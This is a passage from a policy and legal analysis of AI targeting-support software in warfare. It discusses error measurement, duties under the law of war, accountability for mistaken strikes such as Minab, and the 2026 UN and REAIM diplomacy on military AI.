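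The share of nominations that reviewers reject is much more informative when a headquarters also plants known errors in the queue during exercises and records how many reviewers catch. Together, the two figures give an estimate of how many wrong targets get through. Suppose reviewers reject 2 percent of real nominations, all of them correctly, and catch 40 percent of the planted errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, about 5 percent of all nominations were wrong and reviewers missed 3 of those 5 percentage points, or 30 wrong targets in every 1,000 nominations.

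Measuring civilian harm requires comparing the estimate made before each strike with the assessment afterwards. Officials could publish both totals for a campaign, along with how many outside reports of harm they investigated, accepted and rejected. They could also check a random sample of all targets struck, including those nobody had complained about. If they checked 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran and found no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 1 percent. Showing that it was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 checks with no mistakes.

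People outside the targeting command should do this checking, because commanders have an incentive to report few errors, just as aircrews in Vietnam had an incentive to report many trucks. The operational testing office is an obvious choice if it gets enough staff.

The strongest objection to publication is that an enemy could use the figures. If Iran knew that Maven did badly in dust storms, it would move its launchers in dust storms. The Pentagon should therefore give detailed results to the congressional defence committees in secret and publish overall totals some months after a campaign. An error rate for the whole campaign would give an enemy little help, and during the bombing the Pentagon itself announced how many targets it had struck.

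## International law and diplomacy on AI used in targeting

The Pentagon can waive its own tests of targeting software, but it must still follow the law of war. That law places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and those duties are the same whether a target comes from an analyst or from Maven. It sets no minimum time for approving a strike, and no treaty rule has been written for software that recommends targets.

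### The duties behind each approval

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duties in detail. Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A missile launcher qualifies by its nature. A building usually qualifies by its use, so it can lose that status when its use changes, even if no one updates its file, as happened at Minab. When in doubt about a building normally used as a school or a home, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

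Under the rule of proportionality, forces may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Lawyers judge compliance by what the attacker could reasonably have expected before the attack. The comparison therefore depends on identifying the target correctly. If staff mistake a school for a naval building, they weigh civilian lives against a military advantage that doesn't exist.

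Article 57 sets out what those who plan or decide on an attack must do to follow these rules. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Software can help with each of these duties, but only if it is designed to. Maven lets an officer compare weapons by time, distance and fuel, but the officer cannot tell from these which weapon is safest for people nearby.

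The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both accept the core of these duties, though not every detail of the protocol, as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and believe they must. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), applies the customary duty to verify targets to the Minab strike. The Pentagon long denied that custom required a presumption of civilian status, but in 2023 it revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. At Minab the available information did indicate otherwise, because it was out of date, so the presumption would have helped only if staff had treated the age of the record as a reason for doubt.

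### Whether a deadline changes what is feasible

"Feasible" means practicable, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States accepted this definition in a treaty on landmines. A crew under fire can't be expected to check as much as a staff with a week to spare. It is less clear how much checking is feasible when the commander has set the deadline.

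The Pentagon's manual gives commanders wide discretion. Under the manual, a precaution is not feasible, and so not legally required, if a commander determines that it would put the mission or the force at greater risk. On this view, speed can easily count as part of the mission. A first wave that hits a thousand targets at once may stop the enemy from hiding launchers or firing back, and the commander is in the best position to judge the consequences of a delay.

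In *The 'Need' for Speed*, a 2024 essay for the law blog Opinio Juris, Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, specialists in the law of targeting, doubt that speed is always needed. They argue that the pursuit of speed with decision-support systems endangers civilians, and that states have left these systems largely unregulated while debating autonomous weapons. If speed is a choice, the duty to take precautions should limit it, because otherwise a commander could avoid the duty to check a target by attacking sooner.

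The second answer is more convincing for planned strikes on fixed targets. Suppose staff can verify 800 of 1,000 targets before an attack. The commander can strike those 800 on time and leave the other 200 until the next day. If 20 of the 200 are launchers about to move, the commander has a military reason to hurry with those. The other 180 are buildings that will still be there the next day, although the enemy may empty them after the first wave. The commander has to weigh that loss against the risk of hitting a school, but can do so separately for each kind of target.

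A 2000 legal review of NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo supports part of both positions. The committee that wrote it, which advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, described the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute". Commanders had some discretion in how they used their resources, but they had to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. On that reasoning, a government that cut nine of its ten civilian harm specialist posts can't defend a poor check just by pointing out that only one specialist was available.

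Better software can also make the duty more demanding. A commander might once have argued that comparing every old record with a new satellite image was impracticable. If Maven can now do a first comparison in minutes, skipping that comparison is much harder to excuse.

### Reviewing software as a weapon

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" before using it. The reviewers, usually military lawyers working with engineers, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Lawyers disagree about whether these reviews should cover software like Maven.

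The argument against reviewing Maven as a means of warfare is that it injures nobody by itself. Satellites and telephones also help forces attack, but no one reviews a telephone as a weapon. Military lawyers would even have to review weather forecasts if everything that informs a strike were a means of warfare.

Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, has argued that reviews under Article 36 should extend to decision-support systems, because they can shape decisions about the use of force even though they don't fire weapons themselves. Officers who used Lavender said its scores were used to nominate people to be killed, which a forecast doesn't do. Such systems may fit better under the word "method" than "means", because lawyers could then review the whole procedure, such as a list of names followed by a 20-second check, without having to decide whether the software alone is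 a weapon.

A legal review might still achieve little, because a careful staff can use almost any targeting program lawfully, so most programs would pass. The review would be useful mainly if lawyers attached conditions, such as a maximum age for records or a ban on using the program in fog. They would also have to repeat it as the software changed. The developers working with the XVIII Airborne Corps changed Maven in 90-day cycles, which would mean four reviews a year for that software alone, and Defense Secretary Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release.

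### Who answers for a mistake

When a strike hits the wrong people, prosecutors have to prove both the error and what a particular person intended or knew. Human Rights Watch describes war crimes as serious violations committed deliberately or recklessly. Recklessness means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, and the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so it is less clear that recklessness would be enough there. An honest mistake about the facts can also defeat the charge.

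American commanders have taken a narrow view of what counts as a war crime. In 2015, a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, said afterward that the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. The military disciplined 16 people, but none faced criminal charges.

Several groups of people contributed to the mistake at Minab. The people who maintained the database failed to update a record, which looks like negligence, but they didn't order the strike. Palantir's engineers built the software that displayed the record. To convict them of assisting a crime, a prosecutor would normally have to show that they knew they were contributing to one. A reviewer who read the file probably believed the building belonged to the navy. The commanders who reportedly bypassed alerts about old data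 are the most likely to have been reckless, though a defence lawyer would point out that most old records are correct.

Large target lists make it harder to decide whether a commander knew that civilians would be attacked. Suppose a commander approves 100 strikes from a list on which each name has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Each target is probably a militant, but about ten of the 100 people will be misidentified, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is about one in 38,000. The commander can therefore be practically certain of killing civilians by mistake without knowing which strikes will do it. Whether that amounts to criminal knowledge depends partly on whether a court considers each strike separately or the decision to use the list. Bo examined a similar problem for autonomous weapons in a 2021 article, asking whether the crime of attacking civilians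 covers people who knowingly take such risks.

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but this normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If everyone below the commander made an honest or merely careless mistake, there may be no crime for which to hold the commander responsible.

Even before AI, a chain of separate targeting errors could leave no individual criminally responsible. In May 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US officials said they had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency, had worked out its location wrongly, and had checked it against databases that didn't show the embassy's current address. The committee that reviewed the campaign in 2000 concluded that the aircrew were not to blame, because others had given them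 the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information.

State responsibility avoids much of this difficulty. The conduct of the armed forces and intelligence agencies counts as the conduct of the state, so a claimant doesn't have to show which official made the mistake. The claimant must still prove a breach, such as the state's failure to take a feasible precaution, but not criminal intent. Human Rights Watch notes that a government responsible for a violation owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must investigate possible war crimes by its own forces. After the embassy bombing, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for damage to the building.

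China had the power to press for that money, but most victims don't. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and US courts generally reject claims arising from combat abroad. The UN mission that found a violation at Minab can publish its conclusions but can't order anyone to pay. So although state responsibility is the clearest legal route, in practice payment often depends on the state that carried out the strike.

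### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing a proposed treaty that would not cover most of the software in these cases. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days in all to agree on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), defines these as systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if a person has set the type of target in advance. But it does not count if a person approves each target, so Maven, the Gospel and Lavender fall outside the definition. The Pentagon's Directive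 3000.09 also excludes systems that require this approval.

Several of the draft's measures would suit decision-support software very well, but they apply only to autonomous weapons. States would have to test systems in realistic conditions, provide understandable screens, take steps against automation bias, investigate possible violations, and review changes that significantly affect how a system identifies targets.

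Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirmed that the group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text in the last session. The final version keeps the requirement of human control and judgement but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Of these, traceability would have mattered most for accountability, because investigators need to reconstruct how a system reached a decision.

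The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had urged states to keep those requirements. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it also asked for two rules that go further than existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would limit such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without the second rule, a weapon could strike an object that is no longer military, such as the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers but returns to normal service before the strike. A former barracks that has become a school poses the same danger. The rule would keep an autonomous weapon from attacking either, but it would not stop decision-support software from recommending them to an officer.

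The ICRC addresses decision-support software separately and says such software should help people make the judgements the law requires of them, without replacing those judgements. This advice is sound, but the treaty text contains no such rule.

### Those who think existing law is enough

Russia rejects the need for new restrictions. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to weapons using AI. It also argued that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. In a second United Nations transcript, Türkiye says that, in its understanding, the references to human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant control over a weapon.

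The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher made a more careful version of this argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They argued that the law of war could already govern autonomous weapons and that a ban was unjustified. The duties of distinction and precaution don't depend on the technology, so they can't go out of date as a definition of AI might. The same reasoning applies to decision-support systems, and Minab partly supports it. The duty to verify the target already existed, so a new treaty repeating it would have added little.

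Existing law gives outsiders no good way to check whether a commander has complied with it. It doesn't specify what a record of the target review must contain, how long it must be kept or who may see it. Rules on testing, record-keeping and investigation could make existing duties easier to enforce without changing what counts as a lawful target. Austria told a preparatory meeting that clear international rules were also needed to avoid "a myriad of national approaches".

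Supporters of stronger rules disagree about how far those rules should go. Human Rights Watch wants no targeting decision to rest solely on an automated recommendation. Davidovic argues that AI agents that combine intelligence are incompatible with the human judgement the Geneva proposals require, but rejects a ban on using them for that work as unrealistic.

### What the November conference decided

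The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The member states gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The group can also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

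About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations immediately, while the United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. The agreement is closer to the US position on legal force, but its timetable is shorter.

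Some observers told Reuters that supporters should consider a process outside the convention. Willing governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, writing treaties that no opponent could veto. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could influence what allies buy and which operations they join, but it would not bind the countries whose targeting software has attracted the most attention. It would also need a wider definition of autonomous weapons to cover that software.

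### The General Assembly and REAIM

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI more broadly. These resolutions can call for negotiations but do not create binding law.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Covers software that recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | No |
| AI in the military domain, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
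| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | 5 | 9 | No |

The first row comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, and the second comes from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. For the October vote, Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus as the opponents. China and Iran abstained. A French researcher quoted in the article considers China's position deliberately ambiguous because China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions have matured".

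The resolutions on military AI have the wider scope. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI capabilities and "the systems they enable". That wording covers a program that ranks targets for an officer, but it does not specify how long a review should take or what the reviewer must see.

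The December 2025 resolution, which the United States, Russia and Israel voted against, led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices and mentions AI in targeting among the concerns behind it. The delegates had no mandate to negotiate. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the meeting was to produce a factual summary for the Assembly's disarmament committee.

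The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain deal with military AI in general, so they also cover decision-support software. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The non-binding declaration affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training.

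About three weeks before the bombing of Iran began, the United States and China did not sign the summit's document. The United States had endorsed the document from the previous summit, held in Seoul in 2024, so its refusal was a step back from even voluntary commitments.
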